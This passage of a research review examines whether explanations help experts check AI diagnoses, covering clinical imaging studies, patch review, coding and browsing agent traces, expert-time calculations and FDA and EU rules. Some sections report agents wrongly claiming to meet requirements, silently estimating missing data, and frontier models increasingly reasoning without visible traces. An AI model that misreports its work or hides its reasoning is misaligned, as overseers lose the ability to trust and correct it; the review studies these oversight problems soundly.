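Doctors missed by far the most errors with the list of five. This fits poorly with the idea, illustrated by Fok and Weld's three-exit maze, that a person needs to see the alternatives to judge whether the system has picked the best one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. The type of error may also matter. One patient had a melanoma of the eye that had spread, and the list began with "metastatic carcinoma". A radiologist could easily accept that diagnosis because it is right about the spread, even though it is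 the wrong type of cancer.

The radiologists had no upper time limit. The article doesn't compare how long the groups took, although someone could calculate this from the public data. At 250 words a minute, the reasoning would take about 30 seconds longer to read than the standard output.

### When the explanation exposes a bad reason

If a system relies on something irrelevant, a faithful explanation should reveal it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians used chest X-rays and case descriptions to judge why patients had respiratory failure. All saw an AI model's ratings, and half also saw heat maps explaining them.

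The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. With a reasonably accurate model, seeing the model's rating alone improved their accuracy by 2.9 points, and seeing the rating with a heat map improved it by 4.4 points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Biased ratings reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding heat maps did not reverse the drop.

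The heat maps for that model highlighted low bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs. This gave clinicians a good reason to disregard the rating, but only if they knew that the colours showed what the model had used, noticed that the colours lay over bone, and realised that the model was therefore unreliable for this patient.

### The same explanation can help one reader and hurt another

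Explanations can affect people very differently, which an average doesn't show. In the fetal ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, one clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images when she saw only its estimate and on 98% when she also saw the explanation. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some of the ten clinicians estimated fetal age more accurately with explanations, and others less accurately.

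Reviewers who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. But none of the characteristics that Nicolson and colleagues recorded beforehand, such as age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would improve. A hospital could find out by testing its own staff.

The clinicians in this group ignored the model when it was closer to the truth about twice as often as they followed it when it was further away, so over-reliance wasn't their main problem. The model's average error was 9.4 days alone, while the clinicians' was 14.3 days even with its estimates and explanations. Following it more often, whatever their reasons, would probably have made them more accurate.

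Individual results were also mixed in the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 were more accurate with the explanation than with the label alone, 20 were less accurate and 22 did equally well. Each judged only 16 images, so much of this variation could be due to chance.

### How can the findings for physicians and radiologists both be true?

The skin study and Spitzer's study conflict less than they seem to, because a true gain of two or three points would fit both. For the physicians in the skin study, the effect of adding a rationale to the label could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. For Spitzer's radiologists, the gain from long reasoning over short could be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

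There are also reasons to expect a real difference. The radiologists were working in their own specialty, while the primary care physicians were naming skin diseases from a photograph, without the patient's history, and usually got them wrong on their own. An expert can check each step of an argument against what she knows about the disease, but someone with less knowledge has to take more of the steps on trust.

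The radiologists could also check more of the AI's explanation. The case descriptions averaged 55 words and often stated the main findings, such as masses in the liver. If the AI wrote that a cancer had spread because there were masses in the liver, the radiologist could find the masses in the description within seconds, then judge whether the conclusion followed. A physician who reads that a rash has a certain texture has to judge the texture from the photograph, which may be what she finds difficult.

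Reviewers don't reliably notice when an explanation is bad, so better explanations may not solve the problem. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, the radiologists in Spitzer's study accepted it 94% of the time if the step-by-step reasoning contained errors and 91% of the time if it didn't.

Contradictions within an explanation are easier to spot. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were more often right when the explanation contradicted itself, as in the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues.

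If this account is right, a rationale is safest with an expert who can compare its claims with the case. The experiments discussed here can't confirm this, because they also differ in diseases, AI models and definitions of a bare label. The best support comes from maze experiments in which Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how easy an explanation was to check. People missed fewer errors when checking became much easier.

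### Giving people evidence without an argument

In Kim's experiment, sources alone, unlike explanations, led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with a bare answer. People accepted 68.2% of wrong answers with sources alone and 76.9% with both sources and an explanation, so sources alone seem better for catching errors.

Sources improved decisions but added about 11 seconds per question when the AI was right and 30 when it was wrong, perhaps because people who found a conflict needed longer to resolve it. Half the answers were wrong, so the average was about 21 extra seconds per question for eight more correct decisions per hundred, or a little over four minutes for each extra correct decision.

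People opened at least one source only about a quarter of the time. Some said the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant. If a system attached irrelevant links to its wrong answers, people who didn't open them might trust those answers more.

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested another way to encourage checking. When the system diagnosed a chest X-ray, it also showed four X-rays in which physicians had confirmed the same disease, so that the reader could compare them with the patient's. Each of the 69 physicians diagnosed 12 X-rays: three with the system's diagnosis and these examples, three with its diagnosis and a heat map, three with its diagnosis alone, and three without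 AI.

When the AI was right, the physicians' accuracy was 69% with the examples, 65% with the heat map and 64% with the label alone. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 27%, 25% and 27%, respectively. Over all cases, accuracy was about 55% with the examples and 52% with the label alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Solomon and colleagues give 70% as the "overall" accuracy with the examples, but that figure covers only the cases where the AI was right.

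The examples therefore did not measurably protect physicians against wrong guesses, although each physician saw only about one wrong guess in each condition. These figures have the same weakness as those for the primary care physicians. There were 14 possible answers, and someone who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another got the same score as someone who didn't switch.

The examples show what the disease looks like in other people, so the reader still has to judge whether this patient has it. In the skin study, members of the public who saw similar images were misled slightly more often than those who saw only the label. Solomon and colleagues report no review times, but comparing four more X-rays is unlikely to be quick, since physicians in the 2022 experiment took longer with even one typical example than with boxes.

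### Deciding before seeing the AI's guess

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. In both experiments, some people decided on their own and then saw the advice. The others saw it immediately and later reconsidered their answers with it hidden.

Among physicians who got a written rationale, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, presents this as the weak point in the physicians' resistance. But each group had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people, and the measure is the doubtful one described above. Among members of the public, the deferential share was an average of 8.4 points higher when the AI's answer came first, which could be due to chance. The order made no clear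 difference to final accuracy in either experiment.

Deciding first may also make people more likely to ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic software, in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards.

The main drawback of deciding first is that it takes longer, because the clinician has already searched the whole image by the time she sees the explanation. The ophthalmologists in the retinal study took 15.2 seconds per photograph on their own and 11.7 seconds with the label and boxes. If they had decided alone and then spent just two seconds looking at the boxes, they would have taken 17.2 seconds, longer than in any of the study's three conditions.

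Xu and colleagues suggest a less demanding version, in which the clinician sees only a short rationale in routine cases and gets more evidence when her own diagnosis differs from the AI's. That would save her some reading, but she would still have to diagnose every case herself.

Deciding first may still be worth the extra time. In the retinal example, it would take 5.5 seconds longer per photograph than checking with the boxes. If it prevented one missed error in every hundred photographs, an ophthalmologist would spend about nine extra minutes for each additional error caught.

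## Do explanations speed up the diagnosis of faults in software and AI agents?

If explanations save time mainly by narrowing a search, they should help most with software, where there is often far more to search than in an image or a court file. When a program fails, an automated tool may identify the faulty line and propose a change to it (a patch). An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files, running commands or browsing the web. When an agent fails, a tool may identify the step where it went wrong. In both cases an engineer has to decide whether the diagnosis is right. With agents, this is partly a matter of safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts investigating incidents as part of overseeing AI, along with auditing models before release and monitoring them in use (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*).

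An agent leaves a record of its steps, called a trace. Each step contains what the agent wrote about its plans, what it did, and what the computer returned. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) collected 102 failed runs by coding agents. They averaged about 52 steps of nearly 5,600 characters each, which makes the average trace about as long as a short novel. Three-quarters of the text was computer output, such as file listings, and most of it had nothing to do with the failure. Online services produce even more text. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) used logs and measurements that came to roughly 2 gigabytes for the half hour surrounding a failure.

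The fault may also be far from its first visible sign. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that failures typically began within the first few steps but often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. An engineer who starts from the error message at the end may have to read back through almost the whole trace.

One advantage software has over medicine is that an engineer can often test a diagnosis by running the program again. But a patch can pass every available test and still be wrong, so someone usually has to review it.

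### Reviewing a patch with and without the reasoning

*Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (Kang, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest test of guesses with explanations against guesses without them. It presents AutoSD, a tool that debugs roughly as a careful programmer would. A language model proposes a cause for the bug and an experiment to test it. A debugger, which can pause a program and show the values inside it, runs the experiment. The model then assesses whether the result supports the proposed cause. After up to three rounds, it writes a patch, and the record of those rounds is the explanation.

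The capital letter in "Chunked" caused one bug. The patch converted some text to lower case, which could look arbitrary by itself. The explanation included the value from the running program, so a reviewer could see the capital letter. That value is supporting evidence in the same sense as a box around a haemorrhage.

Fourteen students and six professional developers each reviewed six patches, two of which were wrong. They always saw the faulty code, a test that exposed the bug, and the patch. For three patches, chosen at random, they also saw the explanation.

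Kang and colleagues found that review time did not differ significantly with or without an explanation on any of the twelve patches. With the explanation, accuracy was higher on seven patches and lower on two. It was higher on five of the six bugs from real projects. They conclude that developers who had the explanation took roughly the same time and judged more accurately.

There is little evidence for this. About ten people reviewed each patch, five with the explanation and five without, so one answer could change a patch's accuracy in either group by 20 percentage points. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. With so few people, the study could also have missed a sizeable difference in review time, in either direction.

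Participants showed no general sign of over-relying on the explanations. Their accuracy rose on both wrong patches from real projects, although on one artificial bug, the people who answered wrongly had accepted AutoSD's reasoning without much scrutiny. Only 16% of participants liked the explanation for one of the two wrong patches. Perhaps the poor explanation helped them see that the patch was poor too, in which case asking reviewers whether they like an explanation is a bad way to find out whether it works.

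The layout may have kept reading time down. Participants saw a one-line summary of each proposed cause, coloured by whether the experiment had supported it, and could click to read the rest. The professionals still found the explanations too wordy, and only one of the six was satisfied. They said they would have to verify the explanations rigorously, and that even then the explanations would have limited value because they had no connection to what the software was supposed to do. For example, a debugger can show that a variable holds 7, but not whether 7 is the value the business wanted.

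### Checking what an agent did

Twenty minutes of web browsing by an agent is harder to check than a patch, which is short enough for a reviewer to read in full. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. The system shows a trace of the agent's plans, actions and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

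The researchers began by watching people use the existing trace while the agent did three jobs at once. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One job was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another job, a participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket held only two.

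Next, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short written justification with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member wouldn't bring guests. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written justification and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Neither the accuracy nor the times can be compared fairly, because each summary came with different questions and participants were thinking aloud.

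When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's approach made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan doesn't show that kind of mistake.

In the last study, a controlled comparison, twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had the original trace for every answer. For four of the answers they also had a new display, which combined the specification with highlights and links to the relevant text, screenshots and websites. Participants could use the web freely, and a timer turned red after five minutes.

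| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted, i.e. missed errors (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Average time, right answers | 204 s | 211 s |
| Average time, wrong answers | 262 s | 232 s |
| Average time when people caught the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

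*The counts and the first two rows of times are calculated from the published averages.*

When people caught an error, they did so 41 seconds (15%) faster with the new display, though with so few people the true saving could be zero. Over all eight answers, the saving was 12 seconds (5%). Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or two more correct decisions out of 48, because people wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. They missed 11 of the 24 errors with each display.

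People saved time only on wrong answers here, whereas boxes saved time only on correct guesses in the earlier example of the 200 retinal patches. A likely reason is that the specification drew attention to an answer's weak points, such as an assumption or a requirement that the agent hadn't met, instead of collecting evidence in its favour.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second look at the doubtful cases. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement caused this. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

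Both displays included the trace and the agent's description of its own work, so the study compares two ways of presenting an explanation and has no condition that shows a label without an explanation. Participants were also checking an answer rather than a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. They could use the web, so many did the task themselves, which would have reduced any difference between the displays.

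### Replacing the raw record

Explanations save more time when people would otherwise have to work from an unprocessed log. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) asked 20 people, ten of them software developers, to work out why a coding agent had failed. With the raw trace, they took 8.4 minutes and named the right cause 42% of the time. When they could also read a chatbot's explanation of the trace, they took 5.2 minutes and were right 68% of the time. With a report that contained a diagram of the run, a written diagnosis and suggested fixes, they took 3.0 minutes and were right 89% of the time.

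Like the medical studies that compared AI with no AI, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the material supporting it. Participants had to name the cause of a failure, and the report had already named one. A one-line diagnosis such as "the agent ran out of attempts" might have saved nearly as much time. Running out of attempts was the most common failure in the collection, because Joshi had limited some runs to one or two attempts. The accuracy results are also hard to interpret. Each person saw only one failure in each condition, so if Joshi had marked answers simply right or wrong, the scores would have varied far more from person to person than the published ones do.

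In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) turned the traces of coding agents into interactive diagrams. In a controlled study, people were more accurate and more efficient with the diagrams than with ordinary logs. The diagrams show what the agent did and how the steps depend on each other, and they can do this without supporting any particular diagnosis. Explanations of agents may therefore save time partly by making the record easier to read, which a tool could do without giving reasons for its diagnosis.

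### When the explanation needs checking too

A written rationale contains claims of its own, and in software these are often wrong. In *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026), two experienced programmers judged each of 1,756 explanations from three repair tools and found 69.3% incorrect. The tools used GPT-4o and a small open model, both well behind current systems, so the share would probably be lower today.

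Annotators took 182.62 seconds on average to judge one explanation, and the whole job took 178 hours. They had help that a working engineer wouldn't have, because they could see the fix that the project's developers eventually made. But the average also includes time spent understanding the bug, which a reviewer would have to do anyway. Nobody judged the patches without the explanations, so the figure doesn't show how much time an explanation adds.

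A wrong explanation can still help a developer reject a wrong patch. In one case, a function returned a stored piece of text without checking that the text existed. One tool's explanation correctly identified the missing check, while another's claimed that the function shouldn't return that text at all. The second tool's patch was also wrong, even though it passed every test. A developer who knew the code could have rejected that patch because of its explanation, but one who didn't would have found both explanations plausible and had no easy way to choose between them.

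Nguyen Tung and colleagues built a program to filter out wrong explanations. It alters the faulty code, asks the model how to fix the altered version, and then asks whether that fix would also work on the original. If the answers contradict each other, the model's explanation is probably wrong. For the best of the three repair tools, the filter removed half of the wrong explanations and 9% of the right ones. That would reduce the share of wrong explanations from 57% to about 42%. The filter failed most often when the model's answers were wrong but consistent, and such mistakes are also hard for a human reader to spot.

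In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three experts whose entire task was to check explanations. Researchers divide a language model's internal activity into thousands of units called features, each of which responds to certain kinds of text, and other language models write descriptions of what each feature responds to. The experts used the paper's tool to find bad descriptions and decide what had caused these explanations to fail. The description might have missed a pattern in the text, or the feature might respond to such a mix of text that no description would fit.

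The three experts spent 127, 112 and 132 minutes on 138, 167 and 168 labels respectively, or 40 to 55 seconds per label. Deciding whether a description was adequate took them 45 to 56 seconds. Attributing a failure to its cause took longest, at 50 to 65 seconds, and all three called it the hardest part. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against a reference set that one of the authors had compiled with an AI model's help. No one worked without the descriptions, so these times show how long it takes to check explanations, but not whether explanations speed anything up.

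One of the experts usually read the descriptions before the examples of text. One feature had the description "missing". The expert looked for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as inadequate, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. This happened with three features. The experts who looked at the text first did not have this problem. Reading the description first led to wrong rejections because the expert was searching for something too specific, whereas the usual worry is that people who read an explanation first will accept too much.

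### Naming the step where a run went wrong

The tool described in *TrajAudit* comes closest to the task in this section's opening. It identifies the earliest decisive error in a coding agent's failed run, meaning the first step where a different action could have led the agent to succeed. It also writes a justification, for example that the agent misread a request to fix a bug as a request for a new function.

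The tool predicts from the failed test which phase of the work went wrong. It hides most of the computer output in the trace but keeps code changes and anything with words such as "error" or "exception". A language model reads this shortened trace and can reopen any hidden part before it gives a diagnosis.

TrajAudit identified the exact step in 52.0% of the 102 failures, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods. It came within three steps in 65.7%, and its justification was right in 52.9%. With a different language model, it found the right step more often (55.9%) but gave the right justification less often (45.9%), so an engineer can't take a convincing justification as proof that the step is right, or a correct step as proof that the justification is right.

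Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and computing cost. They didn't time engineers using the tool, with or without the justifications, so we don't know whether it shortens the check. Reading one step instead of 52 would remove almost all of the work, but that is only enough to confirm that the step contains a mistake. To confirm that it was the first decisive one, the engineer also has to rule out every step before it. If failures usually begin early, as Zhao and colleagues found, there may be few steps to rule out.

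Engineers who are on call for online services face the same problem with less time. The 2026 research mostly tests the diagnoses themselves, and there seem to be no timed studies of on-call engineers reviewing explanations. The diagnoses are often poor. In one of Gopal and Krishnan's tests, their system got every requested detail right in 14% of cases, and in 36% after they gave it rules drawn from earlier failures. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) reports that language models often repeat the symptom as if it were the cause, or invent a plausible cause. When users couldn't upload files, for example, a model gave the cause as a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, but the real cause was a changed setting in the system that distributes traffic between servers. An engineer would spend time reading that explanation and learn nothing from it.

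Even a good chain of evidence may prove less than it seems. To study their system's failures, Gopal and Krishnan gave a language model the correct answer and had it trace a path from the data to that answer. They warn that a model given the answer can build a chain that the evidence alone would not single out. A model could presumably also build such a chain to a wrong answer it had already chosen.

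The reasoning in an agent's trace may not be what produced the result, which also limits what an engineer can learn from the trace. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The engineer can still test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and letting the agent continue from there. Wang and colleagues had their annotators do this for 30 of the failed runs, at the steps the annotators had identified, and all 30 then succeeded. A successful rerun doesn't prove that the step was the only or earliest cause, and someone has to write the correction first. But it gives the engineer evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's stated reasons.

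## How should scarce expert time be spent on checking automated diagnoses?

A few seconds saved on each check are useful only if the expert can finish more cases, which depends on what else she has to do for each one. The expert time per finished case is roughly

time to read the explanation + time to check the guess + (share of guesses rejected × time for a fresh diagnosis).

In the retinal study, the last term is close to zero because there were only two possible answers. An ophthalmologist who took 15.9 seconds per photograph with the bare label would check about 226 photographs an hour. With the boxes, she would take 11.7 seconds and check about 308, or 36% more. But these laboratory times don't include the rest of her job. If opening the record and sending the result took another 30 seconds per photograph, she would check about 78 an hour with the label and 86 with the boxes, a gain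 of only 10%.

When diagnosing from scratch is slow, redoing rejected diagnoses takes up most of an expert's time. Suppose an engineer needs 30 minutes to diagnose a software fault from scratch and five minutes to check a system's diagnosis without an explanation. With an explanation, she needs four minutes, including the time to read it. She rejects one diagnosis in five and starts over, so a case takes her an average of 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 11 minutes without the explanation and 10 with it. The explanation cuts her checking time by 20% but her total time by only 9%. It would save more if it also helped her after she rejected a diagnosis, for example by ruling out part of the program. If that let her diagnose a rejected case in 20 minutes instead of 30, the average would fall to eight minutes.

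A more accurate system would also save time. If the engineer had to reject only one guess in ten, each case would take her eight minutes with the bare label. But each case would also take eight minutes if the system stayed the same and she missed half of its errors, because she would then reject only one guess in ten. A hospital or company that counts only finished cases can't tell whether its system has become more accurate or its experts are missing more errors.

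### Why checking limits the gain

Even if the system were never wrong, an engineer who spent five minutes confirming each 30-minute diagnosis could work at most six times as fast as she would unaided. Lijo gives the general limit:

speed-up ≤ unaided time / (time to instruct the system + time to wait for it + time to check its output).

He applies it to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. On one set of these tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to grade a finished piece. GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 4.5 minutes to do the work. If an expert reviews everything and reviewing takes as long as grading, the work can be at most about 3.6 times faster (404/(4.5 + 109)). A model that answered instantly would raise this only to 3.7.

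That limit assumes that the expert never has to redo anything. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redid the other 61% from scratch, the work would be only 1.12 times faster. Current models would improve on that speedup, but a better model can't raise the limit unless people also spend less time reviewing.

The same calculation puts the ophthalmologists' limit with the boxes at 15.2/11.7, or 1.3 times their unaided speed. An explanation that shortens the check raises the limit, so explanations matter more as systems improve. If the engineer rejected only one guess in fifty, the explanation would cut her time per case from 5.6 minutes to 4.6, an 18% saving instead of 9%.

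### When can the expert stop checking?

In Lijo's model of checking, there is an error rate, q0, below which a check costs more time than it saves. To stop checking, an expert needs good evidence that the system's error rate is below q0. She can get it by auditing a series of cases thoroughly and finding no errors. If the true error rate were q0, the chance of finding none in n cases would be (1 − q0)ⁿ. Requiring that chance to be at most 5% gives

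n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − q0)), or about 3/q0.

In the earlier example, where q0 was 0.85%, this comes to 352 audits without an error, or 176 hours at 30 minutes each. If missing the disease were so harmful that q0 was 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 audits.

The test would also fail many systems that are good enough. A system with half the permitted error rate would get through 352 audits without an error only about 22% of the time. The audit's reliability depends on the auditor's accuracy. The ophthalmologists were right about only 61% of the retinal photographs when they worked alone, so one of them reading each photograph once could not establish an error rate below 1%. An audit of that system would need several readers or a better examination of the eye.

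Lijo's own experiment shows how much time unnecessary checking can take. An AI model drafted 140 financial briefs without making an error. At the costs he had set, about 67 clean audits would have been enough to justify skipping the review. But an AI reviewer that was not given this record checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs by itself. The 140 briefs drew on only 20 sets of company filings, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated cases would be.

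### Which cases should the expert see?

If the system isn't good enough to go unchecked, the expert can check every case, check only the cases where the system is uncertain, or let less expert reviewers check first and pass on the cases they doubt. The table compares these options for 1,000 cases, of which the system gets 100 wrong. As before, the expert needs five minutes to check a diagnosis without an explanation, four to check one with an explanation, and 30 to make a new diagnosis. She catches 80% of the errors in the cases she checks and never rejects a correct diagnosis.

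| | Cases the expert sees | Expert time | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checks everything, bare label | 1,000 | 123 hours | 20 |
| Expert checks everything, with explanations | 1,000 | 107 hours | 20 |
| Expert checks only the uncertain cases, with explanations | 300 | 44 hours | 52 |
| Others check first and pass on doubts, with explanations | 290 | 45 hours | 48 |

*The figures are illustrative. The uncertain cases contain 60 of the 100 errors, and the cases passed on contain 65. The time of the less expert reviewers is not included.*

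The main reason to have the expert check everything is to catch mistakes that neither the system nor a less expert reviewer would flag. But she then spends most of her time confirming correct diagnoses. Research on visual search has found that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so she may miss a larger share of the errors as the system improves. In the table, explanations save her 16 hours, while reviewing fewer cases saves more than 60.

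If the confidence score is reliable, checking only uncertain cases concentrates an expert's time where errors are most likely. But she never sees the errors that the system makes confidently, such as the confident false alarms in the retinal study. Her cases would also be harder, and would probably take longer than four minutes each to check. If she also checked a random sample of the confident cases, she would catch a few of the errors among them and could estimate how common they are.

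Letting others check before the expert works best when the evidence is easy to read. The law students did well with highlighted court files, where tasks such as comparing two dates don't require a senior attorney. But reviewers pass on only the cases they doubt, so the expert never sees an error they accept. Written rationales seem to make members of the public miss more errors. Reviewers therefore need supporting evidence more than a persuasive argument.

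The last row of the table uses rounded results from the experiment in which crowdworkers could use an AI's verdict on a claim or "do more research". They declined about a quarter of the correct verdicts and two-thirds of the wrong ones. They were judging news claims, and half of the verdicts were wrong, so trained reviewers with a more accurate system could behave quite differently.

Checking only the uncertain cases saves 63 hours compared with having the expert check everything with explanations, but it misses 32 more errors. By Lijo's break-even measure, this is worth doing only if missing an error is less bad than spending about two more hours on checking. The result for less expert reviewers is similar, even before counting their time. That trade-off might be acceptable for mislabelled database entries, but it is hard to imagine accepting it for cancer diagnoses.

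### Learning from outcomes

Some diagnoses can be checked by trying the repair instead of asking an expert. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to diagnose broken machines in its data centres. Each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. The system names the parts that are probably faulty, a technician reseats or replaces them, and the machine goes through its tests again. It returns to service if it passes, and expert technicians take over if it keeps failing.

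Much of the information the system uses still comes from experts. To label a case, an expert reads its full history and the repair guidelines, then decides which parts needed attention. Collecting these labels takes many months for each type of machine. For one type, Google had 6,780 labelled cases but records of 81,015 repairs, each showing what technicians did and whether the machine then passed.

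One part of the system's model learns from the experts' labels to predict which components are faulty. Another learns from the repair records how likely each action is to make the machine pass its next test. A third learns which actions technicians usually take, so that the system doesn't recommend something nobody has tried in that situation.

In a live trial, Google randomly assigned machines to the new system or to the hand-written rules it was replacing. Average downtime fell by 18.3% on machines with Nvidia's H100 chips and by 16.1% on machines with one of Google's own chips. The share of H100 cases that automation could not diagnose fell from 16.9% to 6.1%. The drop probably saved experts more time than a better explanation of the old system's guesses would have, because it left them far fewer cases to diagnose by hand.

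The trial used the part of the model that had learned from experts, so it isn't evidence that a system can do without experts. Wen and colleagues used only a simulation, on 941 past repairs, to test learning from outcomes alone. In 63.4% of cases, the system's suggestions included the repairs that finally worked, compared with 56.2% for the existing system. Such a simulation can't show whether a different repair would have worked sooner.

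The best reason to learn from outcomes is that a machine's test result doesn't depend on whether anyone found the diagnosis convincing. But the result can be hard to interpret. If a technician reseats three parts at once and the machine passes, the system credits all three repairs. If a machine has two faults and the technician fixes only one, the system records a necessary repair as a failure.

Both problems are worse in medicine. Patients often recover without treatment, and a doctor can't try one treatment after another as freely as a technician swaps cables. If a diagnosis misses early eye disease, the result may also take years to appear, or never appear. In software, outcomes could replace more of the expert labels, because an engineer can rerun the program within minutes.

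Google also needed fewer labels because it reused what the model had learned on older machines. When a new type of machine arrived, a model already trained on the previous type needed about a tenth as much data to reach the standard for production. This approach still depends on experts, but it gets more use out of each case they label.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the ability to check a recommendation as a reason to regulate software less. Its January 2026 guidance explains four criteria that software for clinicians must meet to be exempt from medical device rules. The fourth is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they rely mainly on their own judgement. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software show relevant facts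 about the patient and identify any missing or corrupted data.

In a public briefing on the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials advised developers to avoid information overload by prioritizing the facts that matter most for the decision.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours. The model for ward patients described earlier also predicts 24 hours ahead, so it would probably fail too, however clear its explanations were. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

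Most of the diagnostic software in the clinical studies would remain regulated anyway. Another criterion for exemption excludes any software that analyses medical images, so software that reads retinal photographs doesn't become exempt by drawing boxes on them. The guidance also covers what software is intended to let clinicians do, not whether they actually catch its errors. Under the guidance, developers may need to run usability tests "in some cases", according to a transcript, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

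In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. This obligation does not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, by the law firm Cooley. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, which should include most diagnostic software sold as a medical device.

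Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 sets a minimum time for a check or a maximum rate of missed errors. A hospital could therefore comply with both and still not know whether its reviewers catch any errors.

### Do clinicians have time to be the safeguard?

In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of oversight moves responsibility for safety from developers to clinicians. They say patients can't count on clinicians to catch the errors of complex systems, because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention.

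In their example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the AI's guess, the patient may have an unnecessary procedure. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Rejecting the guess is therefore more of a burden for her than accepting it, even if she is sure of her diagnosis. In the formula for expert time, this extra work adds to the time spent on each rejected guess, and a faster check does not reduce it.

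Healthcare providers have made a similar complaint to the FDA, which asked for comments in August 2026 on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. One of the two measures of risk in the FDA's discussion paper is how independently the software acts (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Provider groups say technology companies should be responsible for safety and performance because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026).

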